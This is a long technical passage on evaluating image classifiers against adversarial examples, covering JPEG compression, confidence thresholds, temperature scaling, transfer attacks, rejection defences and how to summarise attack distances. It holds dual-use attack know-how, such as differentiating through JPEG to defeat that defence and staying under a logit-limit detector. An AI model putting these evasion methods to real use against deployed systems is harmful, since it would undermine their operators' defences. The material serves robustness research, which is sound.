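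The final test should be to save the image in a lossless format such as PNG, reload it through the same code that prepares ordinary images, and recalculate the label, confidence and distance. This also catches truncation, swapped colour channels and unexpected resizing. Saving and reloading the unaltered original in the same way shows whether the file handling alone changes the model's output.

### JPEG compression

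JPEG compression removes more of the adversarial change than rounding to whole pixel values does. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding steps are larger for finer patterns, so changes made of fine detail are weakened most. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) measured that, at quality 50, the coarsest patterns kept about 80–90% of their strength and the finest only 15–20%. That paper is about protecting photographs against deepfake generators, but JPEG compression works the same way on any image.

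How well adversarial examples survive JPEG compression depends on the patterns the attack uses. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) used several black-box attacks to create targeted adversarial examples that made a classifier label cats as dogs, then compressed them as JPEGs. An example counted as surviving if it lost less than 0.05 of its confidence. Examples from ECLIPSE and the L∞ version of Square Attack survived far more often than the rest, while very few from SimBA survived.

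Light compression gives a model only limited protection. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) attacked three detectors of AI-generated images and then compressed the adversarial images. JPEG compression at quality 90 distorted the attack and slightly improved the detectors' performance. Stronger compression also made the detectors worse at their ordinary task, and this loss eventually outweighed the benefit.

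An attacker who expects compression can include it in the optimisation. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation and differentiates through that. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that Shin and Song used this method to completely bypass JPEG compression, which Guo and colleagues had earlier presented as a very effective defence.

If the compression quality is unknown, the attack can average over several settings. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) attacked SHIELD, a group of models that receives each image with different parts compressed at randomly chosen qualities. They averaged the logits over qualities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and ran 20 steps of targeted PGD with an L∞ limit of 16 grey levels. SHIELD gave the chosen label for 64.3% of 1,000 ImageNet images, even though the target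 was always the class the models had rated least likely.

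## Choosing the confidence threshold

An attacked image may have to keep its target label after rounding and compression, which is one reason to run the loop to a confidence of 0.95 instead of stopping when the label changes. The threshold affects every distance the attack returns, and the same threshold can be much harder to reach on one model than on another.

### Thresholds in log-odds

A confidence threshold c corresponds to a log-odds margin of ln(c/(1−c)). In the linear example worked by hand, the margin starts at −2.94 and rises by 4 for each unit of L2 distance, so the distance needed to reach any threshold can be calculated exactly.

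| Confidence threshold | Log-odds margin | L2 distance in the linear run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.736 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.285 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.472 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.885 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.463 |

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 adds slightly more distance than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, although the probability rises by less than a quarter as much. After that, each additional nine (0.999, then 0.9999) adds about 2.3 units of log-odds, or 0.58 in distance.

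A target probability above 0.5 guarantees that the model predicts the target class, but with more than two classes a lower probability can be enough. If all the other classes are equally likely, the target probability only has to exceed 0.1 with ten classes, or 0.001 with ImageNet's thousand. Predictions with low probabilities do occur in practice. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes altered images that a model still classifies correctly but with very little confidence, in one case 2.3%, a margin of −3.75.

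The margin at which the label changes therefore differs from image to image, while the logit gap is always zero there. For K classes, the two are related by:

```
logit gap − ln(K−1)  ≤  log-odds margin  ≤  logit gap
```

For a given gap between the target's logit and the largest rival logit, the confidence is close to its upper limit when a single rival has nearly all the remaining probability, and equals its lower limit when all the rivals are equally likely. A confidence of 0.95 therefore needs a gap of at least 2.94. A gap of 5.14 is always enough with ten classes, but with a thousand classes the gap may have to be 9.85.

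### The scale of the logits

Multiplying a model's logits by a positive constant leaves every predicted label unchanged, so it can't make the model harder or easier to fool, but it changes how far an input must move to reach a fixed confidence. In the linear run, multiplying the logits by 3 moves the starting margin from −2.94 to −8.83 and raises the gain per unit of distance from 4 to 12.

| Logits multiplied by | Target probability at the start | Distance to the change of label | Distance to 0.95 |
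|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.736 | 2.944 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.736 | 1.472 |
| 3 | 0.00015 | 0.736 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.736 | 0.810 |

These four models classify every image identically, yet the distance to 0.95 confidence makes the first look more than three times as robust as the last. The part of the distance beyond the decision boundary is inversely proportional to the scale of the logits. In a defensively distilled network, whose logits are about a hundred times larger than usual, that part would almost disappear.

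Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T after training. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training networks to be both robust and well calibrated, explains that this can correct a model's confidence but cannot improve its robustness, because it does not change the geometry of the model's features. A robustness score that changes with T is therefore partly a measurement of confidence.

### Setting the temperature once

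Tanay and colleagues dealt with this by choosing T once for each model, after training, so that the median confidence over the test set was 0.95. Before this adjustment, the median was typically closer to 1.0. They said this was to prevent saturation, but it also puts different models on a similar scale.

```
store the logits z of every test image
find T so that the median of max softmax(z/T) is 0.95
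run the attack on softmax(z/T), with the threshold at 0.95
```

Raising T lowers the highest probability on every image (unless the top logits are all tied), so bisection finds the right value of T. The search uses the stored logits and requires no gradients or further passes through the network.

With this setting, the attack stops when the model is as confident in the wrong class as it usually is in its answers to ordinary images. For a typical image in a two-class linear model, the attack moves the margin from −2.94 to +2.94, so the total distance is twice the distance to the boundary. Scaling the logits then no longer changes the distance. If the model with tripled logits has a median margin of 8.83, the adjustment divides its logits by 3 and the distance returns to 1.472.

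In a two-class model, leaving the logits unscaled and setting the threshold to the model's own median margin gives the same result. This makes the threshold easier to interpret, and a researcher can replace the median with another percentile to ask a different question. With more classes, the two versions can differ slightly because temperature also changes how much each rival class contributes to the gradient.

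Matching the medians matches only one point of the confidence distributions. One model may still give nearly every image a confidence close to 0.95 while another gives many images 0.9999 and many others 0.6. The median also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that is right on 60% of the test images can have the same median confidence as one that is right on 95%, which makes the first badly overconfident.

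A more serious problem for an attack is that the temperature is fitted to unaltered images, whereas the attack may end at an image unlike any of them. Two models could behave identically up to the boundary, at a distance of 0.736, but beyond it the margin could rise by 4 per unit of distance in one and by 2 in the other. They would then reach 0.95 confidence at distances of 1.47 and 2.21, and no measurement on test images would reveal the difference.

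The distance at which the model first predicts t is worth reporting even after setting the temperature. If two models differ in their distance to 0.95 confidence but hardly at all in their distance to this label change, the difference comes from how fast their confidence rises. Code should also store the distance at which the model first stops predicting the correct class, since the path may pass through a third class before reaching t.

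### Models that are seldom confident

A fixed threshold causes the most trouble with models that rarely reach it on ordinary images, and adversarially trained models are often like this. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov et al., 2022) compared 71 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, each with a normally trained model of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were generally less confident, whether they were right or wrong, even on unaltered images.

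Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, measured the logits of ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, trained with and without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the largest and second-largest logit was most often near zero in the adversarially trained network, and few gaps exceeded five. With ten classes, a gap of five means a confidence between 0.943 and 0.993. A threshold of 0.99 would therefore require more confidence in the wrong class than this network assigns to its top class on most images.

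Confidence also depends on when training stops. Seguin and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network's largest logits on the training images stayed small until very late in training, then grew. Two checkpoints of one network could therefore reach 0.95 confidence at different distances, even if the label changed at the same distance in both.

A fixed confidence threshold can distort a comparison of two models' robustness. Suppose both models are linear, and an ordinary one starts at a margin of −2.94 and gains 4 per unit of distance, while an adversarially trained one starts at −1 and gains 1. The label changes at a distance of 0.736 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the second is 1.36 times as robust. At a fixed threshold of 0.95, the distances are 1.47 and 3.94, and the second looks 2.7 times as robust. If −2.94 and −1 are typical starting margins for the two models,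 setting the temperature to equalise them reduces the second distance to 2.0 and restores the ratio of 1.36.

Some models may be unable to reach a confidence of 0.95. Grabinski and colleagues identified an architecture whose confidence is very low with or without adversarial training. It normalises both the features and the weights of the last layer. If both have length one and nothing rescales their product, every logit lies between −1 and 1. With ten classes, the highest possible confidence is e/(e + 9/e) = 0.45. No image could reach 0.95, so the attack would use up its steps every time and the model would look perfectly robust. Dividing the logits by a T below 1 raises this limit.

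Calibration error measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In 2022, Grabinski and colleagues reported a mean error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for robust models and 0.67 for ordinary ones. If the ordinary models were confident and usually right, their average mismatch couldn't be 0.67, so that figure probably reflects a different version of the measure. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied 326 ImageNet models and found that calibration error tended to rise with adversarial training, which at first seems to contradict the 2022 result.

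Both findings are compatible with low confidence, because a model can be poorly calibrated by being underconfident. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes that the standard calibration error does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. The distribution of the model's confidence is therefore more useful than its calibration error for setting a threshold.

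That distribution should be examined separately for each target class. Hesse and colleagues also found that adversarial training worsened what they call class balance, a score that combines how much accuracy and average confidence vary between classes. The score doesn't separate the two, but if confidence varies, the same threshold is harder to reach for some targets than for others. A simple check before attacking is to measure the model's confidence on correctly classified test images of class t. If only one in ten reaches 0.95, a threshold of 0.95 requires the model to be more confident that the altered image belongs to class t than it is for nine in ten of those real images.

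### What extra confidence buys

An attacker who can't compute gradients on the model they want to fool can attack a substitute and hope that the result works on both. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls the substitute a surrogate, and uses "transferability" to mean that adversarial examples made on one model also fool another. Extra confidence on the surrogate helps because the two models' boundaries lie in slightly different places, so an image that has only just crossed the surrogate's boundary may not have crossed the other model's.

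Carlini and Wagner controlled confidence through κ. Their objective rewards raising the target class's logit above the next largest, but only until the gap reaches κ. They trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and tested the images on the other. The share of images that transferred rose linearly from κ = 0 to κ = 20, where it levelled off near 100%. Near-complete transfer to a defensively distilled model required κ = 40. In both cases the gap was measured on the attacked model, which was not distilled, so the distilled model's larger logits don't explain why it required a higher κ.

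These gaps are far larger than any usual confidence threshold implies. With ten classes, a gap of 20 means a confidence of at least 0.99999998, which fp32 rounds to exactly 1. A threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of at most 5.14, about a quarter of 20, so in this experiment it would have achieved at most about a quarter of the possible improvement in transfer. An attack meant to transfer should use a threshold in logits, because at gaps this large the probabilities are too close to 1 to tell a weak attack from a strong one.

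Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, turned this into a stopping rule. They attacked networks that detect manipulated photographs, for example those smoothed with a median filter. The attack stops once the logit for "original" exceeds the logit for "manipulated" by at least c, and fails if it never does. With two classes, this gap is exactly the log-odds margin.

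At first, the attack continued until image quality fell to a set level. This controlled the attack's strength poorly, since a more distorted image was not necessarily further past the decision boundary. The rule of stopping at a confidence threshold was also added to Carlini and Wagner's attack, because standard code does not always reach the requested confidence κ.

The table shows how Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred between detectors of median filtering, using 500 images. BSnet and BC+net are forensic networks, and VGG-16 is a general image classifier. The last column gives the published image quality, converted to a root-mean-square change per pixel.

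| Surrogate and attacked model | Required gap c | Images that transferred | Change per pixel, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 to BSnet | 0 | 8.4% | 0.09 |
| | 12 | 50.6% | 0.47 |
| | 12.5 | 70.1% | 0.68 |
| | 13 | 91.2% | 1.0 |
| BSnet to BC+net | 0 | 0.2% | 0.06 |
| | 50 | 56.0% | 0.63 |
| | 80 | 74.0% | 1.04 |
| | 100 | 83.6% | 1.4 |

On VGG-16, logit gaps of 12 and 13 correspond to confidences of 0.999994 and 0.999998, yet examples with the larger gap transferred far more often. The useful range of the required gap, c, also depends on the surrogate. A gap of 13 gave a transfer rate of 91% with VGG-16, while a gap of 50 gave only 56% with BSnet. Li, Tondi and colleagues attribute the different ranges to the size of each network's logits, so a value of c from one paper can't be carried over to another model unchanged. Dividing c by the surrogate's median gap on ordinary images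 would make values easier to compare across models.

Raising the required gap compared well with a method designed for transfer, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. From VGG-16 to BSnet, that method had a transfer rate of 86.8% after five steps, while the basic iterative attack with a required gap of 13 reached 96.4% with slightly less distortion. Detectors of image resizing were harder to fool. Even with the largest gaps, which changed the image by roughly 8 grey levels per pixel, the transfer rate was between 52% and 84%.

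### Transferring a chosen label

The forensic detectors have only two classes, so the attacker has only one wrong label to aim for. On ImageNet, getting a second model to give the attacker's chosen label is much harder than getting it to make any mistake. In *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020), Li, Deng and colleagues traced part of this difficulty to the cross-entropy gradient, which shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. In an attack with momentum, the accumulated older gradients then dominate, and successive changes to the image point in almost the same direction. They argue that rescaling each gradient before adding it to the total doesn't solve this, because a weak and possibly misleading gradient then counts as much as a strong one.

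Their replacement for cross-entropy is the Poincaré distance, a measure of distance inside a ball that grows without limit near the edge. With u for the logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v for a vector that has nearly 1 for the target class and 0 for all others, the attack minimises:

```
d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )
```

Because v lies almost on the edge of the ball, the gradient grows as u approaches v. A second term pushes the output away from the correct class. With both changes, the success rate of targeted transfer on ImageNet was on average 8% higher than with competing methods. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves u unchanged, so the attack can't reduce this loss just by inflating them, though Li, Deng and colleagues did not design the loss for this purpose.

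The threshold loop takes fixed-length steps without momentum, so the remedy matters more for an attacker who adds momentum and continues well past 0.95 confidence to make the examples transfer to other models.

*StyleAT* (2026) found no sign that running DiffPrivate, an attack on face recognition, for longer makes the image fit the surrogate too closely and transfer worse. The ratio of its success on other models to its success on the surrogate did not fall as the number of iterations rose. This is evidence from one attack on one kind of task, but it agrees with the rising transfer rates in the forensic experiments.

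Recent work on targeted transfer doesn't always require the target to be the most probable class. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) generated images with a ResNet-50, tested them on five other networks, and counted a success whenever the target was among the five most probable classes. The fifth most probable class cannot have a probability above 0.2, so this standard is much weaker than a change of label, let alone a confidence of 0.95. The paper also gives results that exclude images with the target in the top five from the start, which are fairer to compare. Transfer was consistently highest to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and lowest to the older VGG-19.

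High confidence on the surrogate does not guarantee that the attack will succeed on the other model. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) calls transfer between models remarkable but says the lack of any guarantee is an important disadvantage of attacks that rely on it.

### What it costs

A higher threshold requires a larger change to the image. *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a photograph of a goose. DeepFool, an untargeted attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated boundary, changed the image by 0.23%, and the model then assigned 48.57% confidence to albatross and 48.51% to goose. The paper's own version of DeepFool, which adds a chosen target and a minimum confidence, changed the image by 1.57% and reached 95.10% for mongoose. The second change is nearly seven times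 as large, but part of the difference comes from choosing mongoose, which is presumably a harder target for a goose than another bird.

Their step rule also makes the result less exact. Each step points towards the target class and is as long as the estimated distance to the boundary between that class and the correct one. In a linear model, the first step lands exactly on the boundary, so the next step has length zero. If a small overshoot carries the image past the boundary, every later step doubles the logit gap. The final image may be almost twice as far past the boundary as the threshold requires, so bisecting the last step is especially useful here.

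Larger changes are also easier to see. Göpfert and colleagues list the target confidence, the model and the attack method among the factors that determine whether an attack leaves visible traces. People can recognise the patterns an attack creates in very uniform regions of an image, such as a clear sky. The study used only one target confidence, so it doesn't show how much less visible an attack with a lower threshold would have been.

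Very high confidence can reveal an attack to a defender who looks at the logits. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) tracked 1,000 adversarial images through 100 steps of two targeted attacks on ResNet-50. Confidence reached 100% after a few steps, but the target class's logit kept rising. They call the resulting images over-optimised. In their main example, three altered photographs of an arctic fox are all classified as "radio" with 100% confidence, but their logits differ vastly.

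Their detector sets an upper limit on the winning logit for each class. It finds the range containing the middle half of the logits from correctly classified training images, then adds k times the width of that range to its top value. For example, if the middle half of a class's logits lies between 12 and 18, the width is 6, so k = 5 gives a limit of 18 + 5 × 6 = 48. At k = 3, the detector wrongly flagged between 0% and 0.07% of genuine images, depending on the dataset and model. At k = 5, it flagged none.

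This detector is unlikely to catch an attack that stops at 0.95, since genuine images often have much larger logits. It is more likely to catch an attacker who aims for a gap of 20 or 40 so that the example transfers to other models. Because the detector examines only the largest logit, such an attacker could try to stay under its limit by lowering the other classes' logits instead of raising the target's. Ozbulak and colleagues consider it unfair to the defender to assume that the attacker knows about the defence, so their results don't show how well the detector would resist deliberate evasion.

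### Defences that reject uncertain inputs

A defender can also refuse to classify any input on which the model is not confident enough. This makes it easy to catch attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) found that the adversarial examples used to measure the distance to the boundary in robust models had very small logit gaps, well below the threshold under which its detector flags an image.

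Whether rejection works against a stronger attack depends on the model. Grabinski and colleagues found that confidence was useless for spotting PGD attacks on ordinary models, which were often more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. On robust models, confidence could separate wrong answers from right ones. On both kinds of model, it could partly detect the black-box Square Attack, which makes random changes only until the label flips and so leaves the confidence low.

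Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained models specifically for rejection. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to give the correct label confidently everywhere within the distance limit. Their method teaches it to become less certain as the image moves away from the original. For a change δ and K classes, the training label is a mixture:

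```
λ · (correct class) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class),   λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰
```

At a tenth of the distance limit, λ is 0.35. Halfway to the limit, it is only 0.001, so the model should be almost completely undecided. The hope is that it stays undecided beyond the limit and under kinds of attack not used in training.

The defender sets a rejection threshold so that 99% of correctly classified, unaltered images pass. For the new method on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, this threshold was about 0.6. The attacker's threshold has to match it. If the attack stops at a confidence of 0.4, the model misclassifies the image but the defence rejects it. With a threshold of 0.95, an image that reaches only 0.8 is counted as a failure, even though the defence would have accepted it.

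If the defender's threshold is unknown or might change, the attack can maximise the wrong-class confidence within a distance limit and store the highest value for each image. The stored values give a result for any threshold without another run. Stutz and colleagues used this objective, taking the highest confidence in any wrong class. The targeted loop can do the same by attacking each wrong class in turn and keeping the highest confidence.

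They ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the most confident wrong answer for each image. The table gives the robust error, which is the share of wrong answers among the images that an attacker could get past the rejection threshold. Both models were trained on equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images, and the only attacks used in training were L∞ attacks with a limit of 0.03.

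| Dataset and attack | Ordinary adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞ limit 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, L∞ limit 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, L2 limit 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ limit 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ limit 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The new method did much better against the L2 attacks, which neither model was trained on. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse at the distance limit used in training and gave almost no protection when that limit was doubled.

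The calibrated model was also much harder to evaluate. On SVHN, the best single run against the ordinary model produced an error of 52.1%, close to the 56.0% from all runs combined. Against the calibrated model, the best single run produced only 23.6% and the next best 13.7%, while all runs combined produced 39.1%. Confidence is nearly flat around each image, which probably gives the attack little gradient to follow. The best run started from the unaltered image, as the threshold loop does, but that run alone missed about two-fifths of the errors. Stutz and colleagues also needed up to 1,000 steps, compared with 200 for the ordinary model. They accepted a step only if it raised the confidence, and otherwise shortened the next one.

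## From attacked images to a statement about robustness

One run of the loop gives a distance for one image and one target class. To describe a model's robustness, a researcher has to run the loop on many images and combine the results. The choice of targets and how the researcher handles failed runs can change the reported distance by a factor of two or three.

### The procedure

```
for each test image x with correct label y:
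    if the model does not predict y for x:
        record distance 0 and go to the next image
    for each chosen target t:
        run the attack from x towards t
        record t, the number of steps, the final confidence,
               success or failure, and the distance at which
               the model first stopped predicting y,
               first predicted t, and reached the threshold
```

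An image that the model already misclassifies needs no attack. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) gives such images a distance of 0, so that its summary covers the whole test set. Other researchers leave them out, which gives a different number. If a model classifies 80% of the test images correctly and an attack succeeds on half of those, the model's robust accuracy is 40% over all the images, which is the figure leaderboards use, and 50% over the attacked ones.

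A comparison that leaves out misclassified images should use only images that both models classify correctly. Otherwise the less accurate model may be tested on an easier set, because the hard images it misclassified are left out.

The number of images limits the precision of the estimate. If the true robust accuracy is 50%, an estimate from a random sample of 1,000 images will be within about 3 percentage points of it 95% of the time. With 100 images, the margin is about 10 points.

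### Choosing the targets

Some wrong classes are much farther from an image than others. Carlini and Wagner attacked MNIST digits towards every wrong class. With the logit gap as the objective and clipping after each step, the mean L2 distance was 1.95 for each image's easiest target, 3.41 for a random target and 5.89 for the hardest.

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar spread for DDN, the attack that ranked first for L2 distance in AttackBench. The table gives mean L2 distances from runs of 1,000 steps on models without adversarial training.

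| Dataset | Any wrong label | Average over targets | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.42 | 1.95 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.148 | 0.287 | 0.405 |
| ImageNet | 0.362 | 0.844 | 1.224 |

On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues found that the hardest target class was more than three times as far from the original image as the nearest wrong class, even though they tried only 100 of the thousand classes as targets. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the targets were chosen.

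Attacks with random targets show how much an attacker typically has to change an image to get a label chosen in advance. The researcher should draw the targets once, store them and use the same ones for every model.

**The least likely target** is the class with the lowest probability on the original image. It needs one run per image and no random draw, but it usually gives a large distance, which is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker who would accept any mistake. Kurakin and colleagues used the name in this sense, but Rony and colleagues used it for the target that turned out to be hardest after they had tried them all.

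**Trying all the targets** gives the most information. Each successful attack finds a misclassified image, so the smallest distance over all targets is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified image. Measuring each distance where the label changes, instead of at 0.95 confidence, makes the bound tighter. A full set takes 999 runs per image on ImageNet, so researchers often try only the wrong classes with the highest scores.

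Targeting every wrong class can still miss the nearest misclassified image. On MNIST, Croce and Hein compared attacks on all nine wrong classes with five untargeted runs from random starting points, using the same loss. The untargeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy on six of nine models. An evaluation meant to cover any misclassification should include both targeted and untargeted attacks.

### Averages and failed runs

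Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly. The attack changes the label of seven, at distances of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8, and fails on the other three.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean distance, successes only | 0.94 |
| Median distance, successes only | 0.9 |
| Median distance, all ten images | 1.15 |
| Robust accuracy at a limit of 0.5 | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at a limit of 1.0 | 50% |

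If each failure counts as farther away than any success, the median distance over all ten images is 1.15, halfway between the fifth distance, 1.0, and the sixth, 1.3.

Suppose that a stronger attack finds the same seven distances and also breaks the other three images, at 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5. The mean over successes rises from 0.94 to 1.33, and the median over successes rises from 0.9 to 1.15. By either figure, the stronger attack makes the model look more robust. The median over all ten images stays at 1.15, and robust accuracy at both limits does not change.

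This happens in published results. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the target probability instead of the logit gap, the mean distance was 7.60 for random targets but only 4.10 for the hardest ones, because the success rate fell from 71% to 35% and the mean covered only the images still easy enough to break. Attacking the logit gap always succeeded, and the mean distance rose from 3.41 to 5.89, as it should for a harder task.

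Pintor and colleagues set the distance of a failed run to infinity, and Rony and colleagues set it to the distance between the image and a uniform grey image. Both conventions normally give the same median if fewer than half of the runs fail. If more than half fail, the median under the first convention is infinite, which correctly shows that too few runs succeeded to measure a median distance. The mean distance over successful runs is useful only when reported with the success rate.

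The distances also give robust accuracy at every limit, not just one. This matters because the gap between two models can change with the limit. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues compared a network from Mądry and colleagues with one that they had trained on DDN's attacked images. At an L2 limit of 1.5, the two kept accuracies of 67.3% and 87.2%. At 2.0, they kept 38.6% and 74.8%, so the gap had grown from 20 points to 36. (An ordinary network fell from 40.8% to 9.2%.)

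Robust accuracy depends on the distance at which the model first stops predicting the correct class. Using the distance to 0.95 confidence instead would count an image as safe even when the model already mislabels it with a confidence of 0.8.

### Two networks with the same accuracy

Tanay and colleagues used the loop to compare two versions of a network that reads SVHN house numbers. They altered the original network's first layer to respond strongly to 32 patterns that hardly vary across the training images. Both versions classified 92.0% of the test images correctly. On 1,000 test images, the median L2 distance was 1.5 for the original network and 0.067 for the altered one, about 22 times smaller.

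A distance of 1.5 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each value by about 7 grey levels, and a distance of 0.067 changes each by about a third of a level. Saving the attacked images as ordinary 8-bit files, which store only whole levels, would therefore undo part of the attack on the altered network.

Neither median is an exact measure of robustness. Tanay and colleagues report the two figures without the rule for choosing targets, the step size or the number of failed runs, all of which affect the result. Both distances also include the extra distance needed to get from the change of label to 0.95 confidence.

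The comparison is more reliable because the same choices applied to both networks. If the targets were random, for example, both medians are larger than they would be for the nearest wrong class. The ranking can hold even if the errors are unequal. The attacked images prove that the altered network fails at a median distance of at most 0.067, and a better attack could only lower that figure. For the original network to be weaker, its true median would have to be below 0.067, which would mean the attack had overestimated it by a factor of more than 22.

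An error of that size is possible if one network's gradients are useless to the attack. It is unlikely here, because Tanay and colleagues set the temperature to avoid saturation and the attack fooled the original network at a moderate distance. They had also built the altered network to be fragile, which is consistent with the result.

### Why every distance is an upper bound

An attacked image proves that the model makes a mistake at a certain distance from the original, but a closer mistake may exist. Some of the extra distance comes from the loop, which continues past the decision boundary and overshoots the confidence threshold on its last step. Bisection removes the overshoot, but it does not help if the gradient has led the attack to one region of the target class when another is nearer.

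Robust accuracy is biased in the same direction, since every mistake that the attack misses counts as a correct answer. To improve the estimate, one can simply run several attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Rony and colleagues measured a mean distance of 2.08 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.84 with DDN. Taking the smallest distance for each image from these two attacks and DeepFool lowered the mean to 1.69, because different attacks did best on different images.

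### Attacks that look for the smallest change

DDN takes normalised steps, like the threshold loop, but it continues after the label changes and tries to move back towards the original. It stores the total change d and a radius r:

```
d ← 0;  r ← 1
repeat for a fixed number of steps:
    g ← gradient of the attack's objective at x + d
    if x + d is adversarial:  r ← 0.95 · r
    else:                     r ← 1.05 · r
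    d ← d + α · g/‖g‖₂
    d ← r · d/‖d‖₂
    d ← clip(x + d, 0, 1) − x
return the closest adversarial image found
```

The normalised step changes the direction of d, and the next line sets the length of d to r. The radius r shrinks after a success and grows after a failure, so the attack moves along the decision boundary and crosses it repeatedly. The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run.

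In the linear model worked by hand earlier, the label changes at a distance of 0.736. DDN's radius is 1.05 after the first step and 0.772 after the seventh. The eighth step reduces it to 0.733, which is just too small to change the label. From then on, the radius alternately grows and shrinks by 5%, so each pair of steps reduces it by 0.25%, because 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. After 43 steps, the smallest distance at which DDN has changed the label is 0.738.

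DDN needs far less computation than Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the right balance between distance and objective separately for each image. On CIFAR-10, when any wrong label counted as success, DDN reached a mean distance of 0.150 with 100 gradients per image, while the older attack reached 0.154 with about 36,000. On MNIST, the older attack did slightly better, with a mean distance of 1.40 against DDN's 1.46. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than 10 minutes and the older attack more than 35 hours.

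The fast minimum-norm attack of Pintor and colleagues builds on DDN. Until it finds a first adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the remaining logit gap by the length of the gradient, and uses this estimate as its distance limit. In the linear model the estimate is 2.944/4 = 0.736, which is exact. After the first success, the attack raises and lowers the limit by percentages that shrink over the run, which dampens the jumps across the boundary.

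The fast minimum-norm attack also differs from DDN in treating the radius r as a limit, so a change may be shorter than r. Forcing every change to have length r works badly for distances other than L2, such as the number of changed pixels. The attack works with four distance measures, including L2 and L∞, and can start from an image of another class.

Pintor and colleagues gave several attacks 1,000 queries per run and kept the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image. The table gives the median L2 distance to any wrong label for three MNIST networks.

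| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on L∞ attacks (Mądry and colleagues) | Trained on L2 attacks (Rony and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.49 | 4.22 | 2.78 |
| DDN | 1.46 | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| Fast minimum-norm | 1.41 | 1.23 | 2.50 |

On the ordinary network, the distances found by the three attacks agree to within 6%. On the network trained against L∞ attacks, the largest distance is more than three times the smallest, and the ranking of the models depends on the attack. That network ranks first under Carlini and Wagner's attack, second under DDN, and last under the fast minimum-norm attack, behind the network with no defence.

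This seriously limits the argument that comparisons are safer than single numbers. The errors cancel only if the attack works about equally well on both models, and a defence can make one of them much harder to attack without moving its boundary. A 22-fold gap leaves room for such errors, unlike a twofold one. The budget also matters, since Carlini and Wagner's attack put the networks in the right order when Rony and colleagues ran it with up to 10,000 steps in each of nine searches. The medians were 2.11 for the network trained on L∞ attacks and 2.61 for their own.

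### Checking attacks against exact distances

For a very small network, software can prove how far away the nearest adversarial example is. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) does this with Reluplex, a program that treats the network as a set of linear equations and on-off switches. Given a distance, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within it or proves that none exists. Repeating the search with larger and smaller distances gives the minimum distance to within 0.001.

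Their network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and classified 97% of MNIST test digits correctly. They took ten images, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack towards each of the nine wrong classes and used the results as starting points for Reluplex. They then repeated this on a copy with adversarial training. For L∞ distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the copy, and ran out of time on the rest.

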